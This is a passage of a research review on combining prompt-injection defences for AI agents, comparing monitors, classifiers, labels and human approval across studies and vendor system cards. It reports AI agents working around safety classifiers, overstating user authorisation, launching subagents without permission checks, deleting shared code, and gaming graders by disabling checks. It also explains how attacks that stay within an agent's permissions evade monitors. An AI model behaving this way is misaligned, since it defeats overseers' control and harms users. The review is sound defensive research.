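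| Defence | Attack success, smaller model | Attack success, larger model | Tasks completed without attack, smaller model | Tasks completed without attack, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% | 50% | 99% |
| Marking and detector | 10% | 0% | 37% | 100% |
| List of allowed tools | 42% | 67% | 78% | 99% |
| Task-specific monitor | 1.3% | 7.7% | 71% | 99% |
| Task-specific monitor, marking and detector | 0% | 0% | 44% | 100% |

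On the smaller model, adding the monitor to marking and the detector cut attack success from 10% to zero. Adding marking and the detector to the monitor stopped only two more attacks, which could be chance. On the larger model, adding marking and the detector stopped 12 attacks that the monitor alone had let through. But marking and the detector stopped every attack on that model without the monitor, so that run cannot show what the monitor added.

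All 14 attacks that passed the task-specific monitor came from one task, in which the agent had permission to write a report about pressure readings and the attack made the report false. The attack stayed within the agent's permissions, but marking and the detector stopped it in these tests. However, the success check counted a false report only if it contained the attacker's exact phrase, so it may have missed reports that paraphrased it.

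The test's design also partly explains the monitor's low figures. The check for success does not use the monitor, but the monitor's permissions exactly match the check's list of authorised actions, whereas a real developer's permissions would have gaps. To see how much the rules matter, the researchers ran each monitor on 33 variants of attacks that had worked. The list of allowed tools would have let through 27, simple argument checks 18, stricter argument checks 6 and the task-specific monitor 1.

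The effect on utility depended on the model. The smaller model often made unauthorised calls even without an attack, and the monitor raised its completion rate from 50% to 71% by blocking them. Adding marking and the detector then lowered the rate to 44%. The defences did not measurably reduce the larger model's utility. The attacks were static, so the results don't show how well any of the defences would work against an attacker who revised his text to get past the detector.

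### The simulated worst case

The researchers used a simulation to study attacks and human reviewers that they had not tested with real models. The simulation used working code for the tools, monitors and success check, but a formula determined whether the model obeyed an injection. The table compares a single disguised attack with a completely compromised model, which obeys every injected instruction and tries every attack in the study's library. Harm is the severity of the worst action in each run, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged over all runs with the compromised model.

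| Simulated defence | Success of one attack | Success with a compromised model | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking and detector | 7% | 100% | 10.00 |
| Task-specific monitor | 4% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, marking and detector | 0.3% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, with human approval of severe actions | 4% | 23% | 0.69 |
| Monitor, with human approval also triggered by a label | 1% | 9% | 0.26 |
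| Human approval triggered by a label, without a monitor | 18% | 100% | 10.00 |

Marking and the detector made a single attack less likely to succeed but left the worst case unchanged, largely because the simulation assumes that these two defences have no effect on a compromised model. The attacks that got past the monitor used permitted actions, such as writing a false report. This result is more informative because it comes from running the monitor's rules on the attacks.

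The simulation also assumed that marking and detection weaken as an attacker keeps trying, so their failure rate reached 100% within 25 attempts. The data from real models contradicted this. The researchers used the success rates they had measured with marking and the detector in place to calculate the chance that the most effective kind of attack would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts. The chance was 38% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. A real attacker who learned from each failure might do better, as the attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study did against similar defences.

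The simulation also wrongly assumed that attacks it ranked as stronger would always work more often. In a separate test, the smaller model obeyed 50% of attacks at one strength level and 4% at the next. The levels were different kinds of attack rather than steps on a single scale. Neither failed assumption changes the monitor's limit for a compromised model, because that limit does not depend on how easily the model is misled.

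### Simulated human approval

The study used a simulated reviewer rather than human reviewers. The simulated reviewer missed 10% of harmful requests at first and more as requests accumulated. Requiring its approval only for severe actions added no protection beyond the task-specific monitor, which had already blocked every severe attack.

Review helped when a provenance label triggered it. If the agent had read untrusted content, less severe actions also needed the reviewer's approval, including permitted ones such as writing a report. This cut attack success with a compromised model from 23.1% to 8.7%. The agent made an average of 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task, and task completion fell by 0.8 percentage points.

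Without a monitor, review failed because the compromised model could keep sending requests. If a reviewer misses one harmful request in ten, the chance of missing at least one of 20 is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In the simulation, even a reviewer who never tired let a severe action through in 92.6% of runs. The researchers then added a fixed limit, under which the system automatically refused every request after the first. For a reviewer with normal fatigue, the limit reduced the share of runs with a severe action from 100% to 17.3%, but it also lowered completion of ordinary tasks by 4.1 points.

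The simulation also illustrates a risk of having one layer trigger another. In one setup, the monitor was weaker and the reviewer saw less severe actions only when a label triggered a review. With perfect labels, severe actions occurred in 1.5% of runs. When the labels failed completely, the figure rose to 7.7%, because the reviewer no longer saw many of the harmful requests.

### Removing and adding layers

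An ablation study repeats a test with one component removed to see what that component contributed. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran one on a chat model, not a tool-using agent. The model's instructions contained three secrets, and an automated attacker sent it 10 messages per round for up to 500 rounds, revising the messages between rounds.

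The full set of defences included warnings in the prompt, input screening and an output filter that blocks any reply containing text from the instructions. With all of them in place, nothing leaked in any of three runs of 5,000 attacks. Without the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale that gives 0.30 for each secret, so none revealed a complete secret. When used alone, each of the input and prompt defences failed badly in fewer than 300 rounds, with scores of at least 0.9. Combining them therefore helped considerably, even without the output filter.

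The output filter alone also had a perfect record, so the study cannot show that the other layers added anything. That record is weaker evidence than it appears because both the filter and the scoring program look for exact text, so a paraphrased or encoded secret could get past the filter without being counted as a leak. The study did not measure how many legitimate replies the filter blocked. Most of the researchers also work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

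In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) also tested chat models, but against jailbreaks. Their defence marks the user's message, adds a safety reminder, and has the same model review its answer in a fresh context before releasing it.

| Model | Defence | Success, fixed attacks | Success within ten attempts |
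|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All three layers | 9.7% | 45.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 21.7% | 47.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All three layers | 4.0% | 11.7% |

On Qwen, marking alone let through 20.3% of the fixed attacks. Adding the reminder lowered this to 18.3%, and adding the output review lowered it to 9.7%. Bayoumi and colleagues explain the difference by noting that marking and the reminder both depend on the model following an added instruction. Of the harmful responses the attacker obtained against marking, he also obtained 73% against the reminder. However, he beat the reminder on 60.3% of all the responses he sought, so the overlap would have been about 60% even if the two defences failed independently.

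An earlier version of the system used a classifier to decide which messages needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The other defences never ran on those requests, so they could not catch the classifier's mistakes. Applying all the layers to every message solved this but increased unnecessary refusals. On a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. Only 16 of the 49 refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama came from the output review.

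Paul and Nandy's four-layer defence protects agents. They tested each layer separately before combining all four. The table shows how often four kinds of attack succeeded on their six-agent system.

| Defence | User's input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Attacks on the coordinating agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt warnings only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
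| Content checks | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limited tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Each layer mainly stops the attacks that pass through the part of the system it checks. For example, content checks stop most hostile text in tool results, but signatures stop none of it. For each kind of attack, the best single layer accounts for most of the improvement.

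The table also gives a rough test of whether the four layers fail independently. For attacks on the coordinating agent, multiplying the layers' separate effects predicts a success rate of 1.3%. The observed rate was 3.4%, but the difference is only about five successful attacks out of 150 instead of two. In the other three columns, fewer attacks succeeded against the combined layers than this method predicts, so there is no consistent sign that the layers fail on the same attacks.

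Paul and Nandy report overall figures of 31.2% before the combined defence and 4.2% after it, but only the first agrees with their table. Averaging each row, weighted by the number of attack types, gives 31.2% before and about 3.2% after. They did not measure how many tasks the system completed. The content classifier had a false positive rate of 2.3%, but this does not show how often false positives stopped a whole task.

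### When layers interfere with each other

In *DefenseComposer*, the largest study of combinations, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 65 configurations from 13 existing defences and tested them, along with an undefended agent, on AgentDojo. They also wrote attacks against three of the combinations, using knowledge of the defences and their order. The table gives the results for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

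| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | not comparable |
| Delimiters and ToolFilter | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% |
| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% |
| Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

Delimiters and Spotlighting mark outside text, and ToolFilter limits which tools the agent can use, as a simple permission would. TaskShield checks proposed tool calls against the user's task. PromptArmor and CommandSans clean tool results. The first combination preserved almost all of the agent's utility and used 40% fewer tokens than the undefended agent. The four-layer combination had a slightly lower attack success rate on fixed attacks, but the agent completed almost no tasks with it, and it was no safer against tailored attacks.

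The tailored attacks differed for each combination, so Chen and colleagues also ran each set on an undefended agent. The attacks tailored to the four-layer combination succeeded 14% of the time against the undefended agent and 8% of the time against the defended one. With 100 runs of each, chance could explain that difference. The success rate of the attacks tailored to TaskShield and CommandSans fell from 44% without the defences to 11% with them, which is much stronger evidence of protection.

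The four-layer combination failed 38 ordinary tasks, and the researchers attributed 30 of those failures to defences interfering with each other. In another combination, marking altered a file's identifier, so the agent could no longer open the file. In a third, one defence reworded a message that the user wanted posted exactly as written. Such failures also stop attacks, which can make a combination look secure.

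Chen and colleagues recovered some of the lost task performance by preserving information about where cleaned text had come from. The four-layer combination then completed 35% of ordinary tasks, up from 5%, and the fixed attacks still failed. But the simpler pair of defences completed more than twice as many tasks.

The comparison also supports using different kinds of defence. Attacks succeeded on average 1.7% of the time against thirteen pairs that combined text processing with a restriction on tools or a check on calls, and 7.1% of the time against thirteen pairs that only processed text. In both groups, the task completion rate was on average 16 to 20 percentage points lower than with the better of the two defences alone.

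### What each layer added, and what remains untested

The table compares several combinations of defences, each with and without one of its layers. The results come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Layer added | Existing defence | Kind of test | Attack success | Effect on ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Marking and detector | Agent, smaller Qwen model, fixed attacks | 10% → 0% | Tasks completed: 37% → 44% |
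| Marking and detector | Monitor | Agent, larger Qwen model, fixed attacks | 7.7% → 0% | Tasks completed: 99% → 100% |
| Label-triggered human review | Monitor | Simulation, compromised model | 23.1% → 8.7% | Tasks completed: 98% → 97% |
| Output filter | Prompt and input defences | Chat model, adaptive attacks | 0.5% → 0% | Not measured |
| Output review | Marking and reminder | Chat model (Qwen), fixed attacks | 18.3% → 9.7% | Harmless questions refused: 13.2% → 19.6% |

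The first two rows are the best evidence that monitors and classifiers complement each other in an agent, but both come from fixed attacks on small models. Adaptive tests of agents have covered only looser versions of the combination. Chen and colleagues tested marking combined with limited tools, but their attackers had little chance to revise their attacks. Their automated search allowed at most five attempts per task, and only eight to ten tasks counted for each combination. AutoDojo tested DRIFT, another such combination, but the attacker did not know which defence was in place.

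None of these experiments combined CaMeL's or FIDES's labels on individual values with a separate classifier. Chen and colleagues tested CaMeL only on its own, and it completed 30% of ordinary tasks. Human review triggered by labels has been tested only in simulation, and Paul and Nandy's four layers have been tested only against a fixed set of attacks.

The attack most worth testing against the full combination is one that stays within the agent's permissions and gets past its classifier. The false pressure report is a natural starting point because it already passed the task-specific monitor. An adaptive attacker would only need to reword it until the classifier missed it too. Nobody has yet tried this on a real model.

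## What developers report and what happens in use

Anthropic's Claude Code combines classifiers with permissions by default. Since August 2026, new sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode, which reviews the agent's actions without asking the user about each one. Anthropic has published tests of this setup and some data on how people use it.

### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that first checks each action against permission rules. These allow tools that cannot change anything, edits inside the project folder, and actions the user has specifically approved in advance. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to an action classifier, which checks whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised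 it. An input classifier also checks each tool result before the agent reads it, and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection.

Auto mode uses provenance only coarsely. Its action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so hostile text in a web page cannot reach it directly. Without tool results or labels on individual values, the classifier cannot determine where a value came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it made up. CaMeL's tags would show the number's source, but Anthropic accepts losing this information in exchange for resistance to injection.

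Delegation causes a problem like the one Peters-Gill and colleagues found in multi-agent CaMeL. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction sits where the user's request would normally be, so any action it calls for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before handing it over, and checks the subagent's actions again before returning its results, though this second check can only add a warning.

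In tests of an early version, the action classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Better detection of hostile text would not fix these mistakes, because they come from misinterpreting the user's request.

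Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened it, the miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### Results by product surface

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports attack success rates for several product surfaces, with and without safeguards. Anthropic published the card in September and upgraded the model to Fable 5.2 in November.

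| Surface | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success per attempt, safeguards off | Success per attempt, safeguards on | Scenarios with a success, off | Scenarios with a success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Trained attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding | Stronger trained attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer through its screen | Trained attacker | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
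| Web browsing | Fixed attacks | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

"Safeguards on" means the input classifier alone in the first three rows and auto mode with both classifiers in the last. Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, supplied the trained attackers. It trained the coding attackers on the same 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then used them against the newer models without retraining.

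Against the stronger attacker, the input classifier cut the success rate per attempt by more than three-quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and they risk detection with each attempt. That is true of an attacker with one target, but Anthropic also notes in the same card that one email sent to a thousand inboxes attacks every agent that summarises them. This gives the attacker many attempts without emailing any one address repeatedly.

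The input classifier helped some models much more than others. It cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 90.93% to 18.21% for Claude Opus 5, but only from 19.47% to 15.76% for Claude Sonnet 5. About a fifth of the attacks that worked on Opus 5 also got past the classifier, compared with about four-fifths for Sonnet 5. If the classifier had stopped the same proportion for both, Sonnet 5's rate would have been about 4%. The classifier may largely miss the same attacks that still work on a resistant model, in which case the two layers together would protect less than their separate scores suggest.

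The card gives no coding results with the action classifier added, and its attack tables do not show how many legitimate tasks the agent completed with the safeguards on.

### A safeguard that made injection easier

The coding results for Fable 5.1 mostly reflect a different model, the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic runs separate classifiers to stop users from getting help with hacking or biological weapons, and when the hacking classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the test with the first coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 answered, and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64%, and all the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8.

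A defence against malicious users therefore made ordinary users more vulnerable to injection, because their work was switched to a model that was easier to fool. Chen and colleagues found defences interfering with each other in the laboratory, and here it happened in a product on sale. Anthropic says it is working on the interaction.

In the stronger test, no attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered. But the hacking classifier decided which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so nobody knows how the model would have handled those. Falling back to Opus 4.8 also did no measurable harm on Gray Swan's wider benchmark, where one attack succeeded in the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered.

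### The same model with a different score

That benchmark replays attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions and estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In the September card, the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and tested with the fallback switched on. On the revised benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 0.1% at one attempt and 1.0% within 15. Its rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it controlled a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding, and zero when it used other tools.

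A stronger attacker can change the results even more. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. By September, Gray Swan's stronger attacker was succeeding against the much newer Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios. The scenarios may have differed, but the most likely explanation is that the attacker improved.

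Resistance to attacks during screen control, by contrast, appears to have improved from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, although the two models may not have faced equally strong attackers. Single attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Fable 5.1 failed in 2 of 14 scenarios over the same number of attempts.

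The zero for web browsing also reflects the whole product, including its safeguards. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, a result that Anthropic obtained with safeguards on. Across the September card's 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in seven with safeguards off and in none with auto mode on. Testers had developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and nobody had revised them to get past auto mode.

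Some older figures were also wrong. Gray Swan discovered that, in tests for earlier cards, Claude 5 models could reason before acting in runs labelled "without thinking". In the corrected screen-control tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, reported that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. It also warned that Opus 5.5 follows some malicious instructions more readily than earlier models do.

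### Comparing companies

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and 99.99% of direct attempts to override its higher-ranking instructions, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The first figure implies a failure rate of 2.87%, which is not comparable with Fable 5.1's 0.1% because the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

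Gray Swan's benchmark uses the same attacks on every model. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from a developer other than Anthropic, had an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%. However, Gray Swan tested the Claude models without injection-specific safeguards but with Anthropic's misuse classifiers running, and tested the others through their public services, which may include their own safeguards. The comparison also comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result.

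Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks it had optimised against Opus 4.7. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time under Auto-review, the comparable mode in Codex, and 19.03% of the time with full access. The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, so it left out the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

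The test provides little evidence about auto mode itself because there were almost no successful attacks for it to stop. With safeguards off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if each of the three models faced all 720. Later that month, an outside researcher, wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that attacks on the same combination of model and mode succeeded 60–80% of the time in a small sample. The two results are compatible, since the first test measured how well old attacks transfer to a new system, while the second measured what a skilled attacker can do when targeting that system.

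The security company PromptArmor reports that it has successfully attacked frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*, its own benchmark of office tasks. PromptArmor sells security services, so unlike a model developer, it has an incentive to show that models are vulnerable.

### How often people approve

Several defences rely on asking the user for approval. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to act, and an earlier company figure was 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high rate does not prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they evidently examine some requests more closely than others.

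Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point turned off Claude Code's permission checks or its prompts for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence about people's attention to permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

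The published counts also show how far the two kinds of check fail together:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If they had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the share of dangerous commands caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to spot too.

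The testers missed 86% of harmful requests, far more than the 10% that the simulation in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* assumed its reviewer would miss at first. They may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they were in a mock environment with nothing of their own to lose. But the dangerous command was in plain view, whereas an attacker would try to make it look routine. Dongol's result about exact approval helps in practice only if Alice reads what she approves, and this experiment suggests that she will read less closely the more often the agent asks.

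Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode's classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action, and advises against using it to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure.

### Incidents in deployed agents

The best-known vulnerability of this kind is EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Cross describes it as an indirect injection that could extract data without any action by the user. User approval could not have stopped it, because the attack did not require approval.

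Agents have also caused harm without an attacker. Anthropic's internal log of such cases includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a shared server, and another that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Both agents had enough access to do this, so the permissions in force did not stop them. Provenance labels on outside content would probably not have prevented the deletion, because the agent was acting on a user's genuine instruction.

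Auto mode's action classifier has since stopped similar actions. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site and was blocked. The classifier also stopped Claude from granting full administrative control when the task required read-only access to billing records. A narrow permission could have prevented the second action too, but someone would have had to write it in advance.

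Anthropic's internal monitoring also found Fable 5.1 getting around checks. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started subagents with permission checks disabled. Anthropic puts all of these at under 0.01% of the completions it monitored and says the model was trying to finish the user's task. They still matter for combined defences, because an agent that can launch another agent without checks effectively has every permission. The security arguments for CaMeL, FIDES and Progent depend on the model being unable to switch off the monitor, and these cases show that a product can fail to prevent this even when nobody attacks it.

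Despite its better score on the injection benchmark, the same model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it cannot verify. In the travel refund example that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, an attacker would exploit this weakness.

### What goes uncounted

Reports from use include only the events that someone noticed. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached another company's systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Anthropic then searched its old test records and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had complete transcripts of these tests, which it ran itself, but it missed the incidents until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The incidents were not prompt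 injections, but a successful injection in a customer's mailbox would be easier to miss, especially if the agent's final reply gave no sign of it.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions also leaves out any harm that its safety system failed to flag. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the severity, and the data came only from accounts that had agreed to share it. Users also chose their own mode, so those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work.

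Counts of blocked actions are just as hard to interpret. At Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, as it did in the early tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of 25 calls is 1 − 0.996²⁵, or about 10%. Someone would have to examine the refusals to find out how many prevented harm.

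The number of attempts is also unknown. A month without a reported injection could mean that the defences stopped many attacks or that nobody tried. The published evidence is also biased, because companies choose which incidents and tests to disclose, and outside researchers mostly publish attacks that worked. Anthropic was unusually candid in publishing a 56.87% success rate against its own product in the Fable 5.1 card, but that figure comes from a test. Estimating how often real attacks succeed would require a count of all the attacks that reached users' agents, including those that failed, which Anthropic's reports do not give.

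## What a convincing evaluation would have to include

There is still little official guidance on testing agents against prompt injection. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks for language models. CAISI, the American AI institute within NIST, introduced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, writing that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". MeriTalk reported that CAISI has also asked companies how they measure the security of their agents. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that leaves out both agent evaluations and red-team testing, in which testers play the attacker.

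The official advice most directly about injection is CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from January 2025. Most of the other requirements come from researchers who built or attacked particular defences.

### The attacker

Narisetty and colleagues ask for a written threat model. Without one, readers may credit a defence for a low attack success rate that is due to a weaker attacker.

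A convincing evaluation would also have to include an attacker who adapts, and an experiment by CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute shows how much that can matter. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. The testers developed new attacks on a random subset of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and tried them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings, though the testers hadn't tuned them there. Holding back some tasks was good practice, because an attack tuned and scored on the same tasks may work only because of quirks in those tasks.

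A convincing test of a combined defence needs an attacker who knows every layer and attacks them together. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard can be combined to get past both. If one team attacks the classifier and another attacks the model, each may report that the other layer would have stopped its attack, even though nobody has tried the two attacks together.

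Some of the attacks must stay within the agent's permissions. Narisetty and colleagues want to study such attacks next. If every attack in a test needs a forbidden tool, a perfect score shows only that the monitor can block forbidden tools. Such a test would miss attacks like the false pressure report and the inflated refund.

### Counting successes and weighing them

The check for whether an attack succeeded should not depend on any defence's verdict. Otherwise, a classifier that misses an attack also removes that attack from the count. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* uses an independent automatic rule and also audits it. Two people labelled the same 200 attack runs by hand, judging whether the model had proposed the attacker's action. One had written the rule and agreed with it on 96–97% of runs. The other worked from shuffled records that did not show the model, the defence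 or any earlier labels, and agreed with the rule on 99–100%.

An early round of the audit led the researchers to stop counting a run as a success when the agent had read a secret file but not sent it anywhere. The remaining disagreements showed that the rule misses some paraphrased or malformed attempts. The software also could not interpret the final output in 13% of the smaller model's attack runs, so the researchers treat their attack rates as lower bounds.

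Checks on whether an agent completed the user's task can also be wrong. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI post by Hamin and Edelman, describes models that passed automated grading without doing the intended work, for instance by disabling a program's internal checks. Evaluators who don't read the run records could mistake this for high utility.

A single average also doesn't show which attacks worked. CAISI tested attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but the data theft rarely worked, while running a malicious script often did. Two defences with the same average could therefore leave very different risks, which is why CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately.

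Weighting successes by severity helps, but someone has to choose the weights. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* assigns them by tool, giving 3 out of 10 to writing a file and 7 to deleting one. The false pressure report therefore scores 3, although at an industrial plant it could do more damage than most deletions. The researchers acknowledge that an operator might rate it higher.

### Layers, labels and rules

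According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, auto mode combines its input and action classifiers "so that the two layers fail independently". But the card's browser results cover only an agent with neither classifier and an agent with both. Measuring what each one contributes would also have required testing each classifier alone. For labels, classifiers and permissions together, a full comparison takes eight configurations (2 × 2 × 2), with attacks adapted to each one, because a strong layer can otherwise make a useless one look effective.

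A convincing evaluation would have to audit the labels separately. Narisetty and colleagues say that every system they surveyed under-specifies how data gets its initial labels, and that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. The FIDES experiments used hand-labelled test data. Without an audit, a reader could mistake a good score on such data for evidence that the system would protect a real mailbox.

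The same applies to permissions. In a simulation for *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, the average harm that a completely compromised model caused behind the strictest monitor rose from 0.69 to 1.62 out of 10 when each policy rule had an 80% chance of being present. Human review triggered by a label lowered it to 0.80, which is still more than the monitor alone allowed with all its rules.

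### What the defence costs the user

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) and *PIPETTE* (2026) both require few successful attacks and a high rate of task completion, with and without an attack. An agent that notices an injection and then abandons the user's task fails by this standard, although its attack success rate would be zero. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* counts false blocks separately, because an agent may still finish its task after a monitor has wrongly stopped it once or twice.

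None of these measures shows how often the agent interrupts the user. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two that do. For each run, they count the tool calls that the policy does not allow automatically and that a person would therefore have to approve. The approval load is the total of these counts over all the tasks the agent completed. The task completion rate at k is

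TCR@k = (tasks completed with at most k approvals) / (all tasks)

TCR@0 measures what the agent can do without help, and TCR@∞ measures what it can do with unlimited requests for help. The table gives average results on AgentDojo for agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Approval load | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, approval for every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
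| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is their own system, built on FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies so it can avoid steps that would need approval. On o4-mini, Prudentia roughly halved FIDES's approval load, from 36.8 to 19.2, but completed slightly fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

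These measures correct an unfair comparison. Earlier papers gave the agent with labels no approvals but let the undefended agent act freely, in effect comparing TCR@0 with TCR@∞. Part of the reported loss of utility, which reached 30% on AgentDojo, came from that mismatch. However, the benefit Kolluri and colleagues measure depends on their baseline, an agent that asks for approval before every consequential call. Labels would add interruptions for the many Claude Code users who have turned such checks off.

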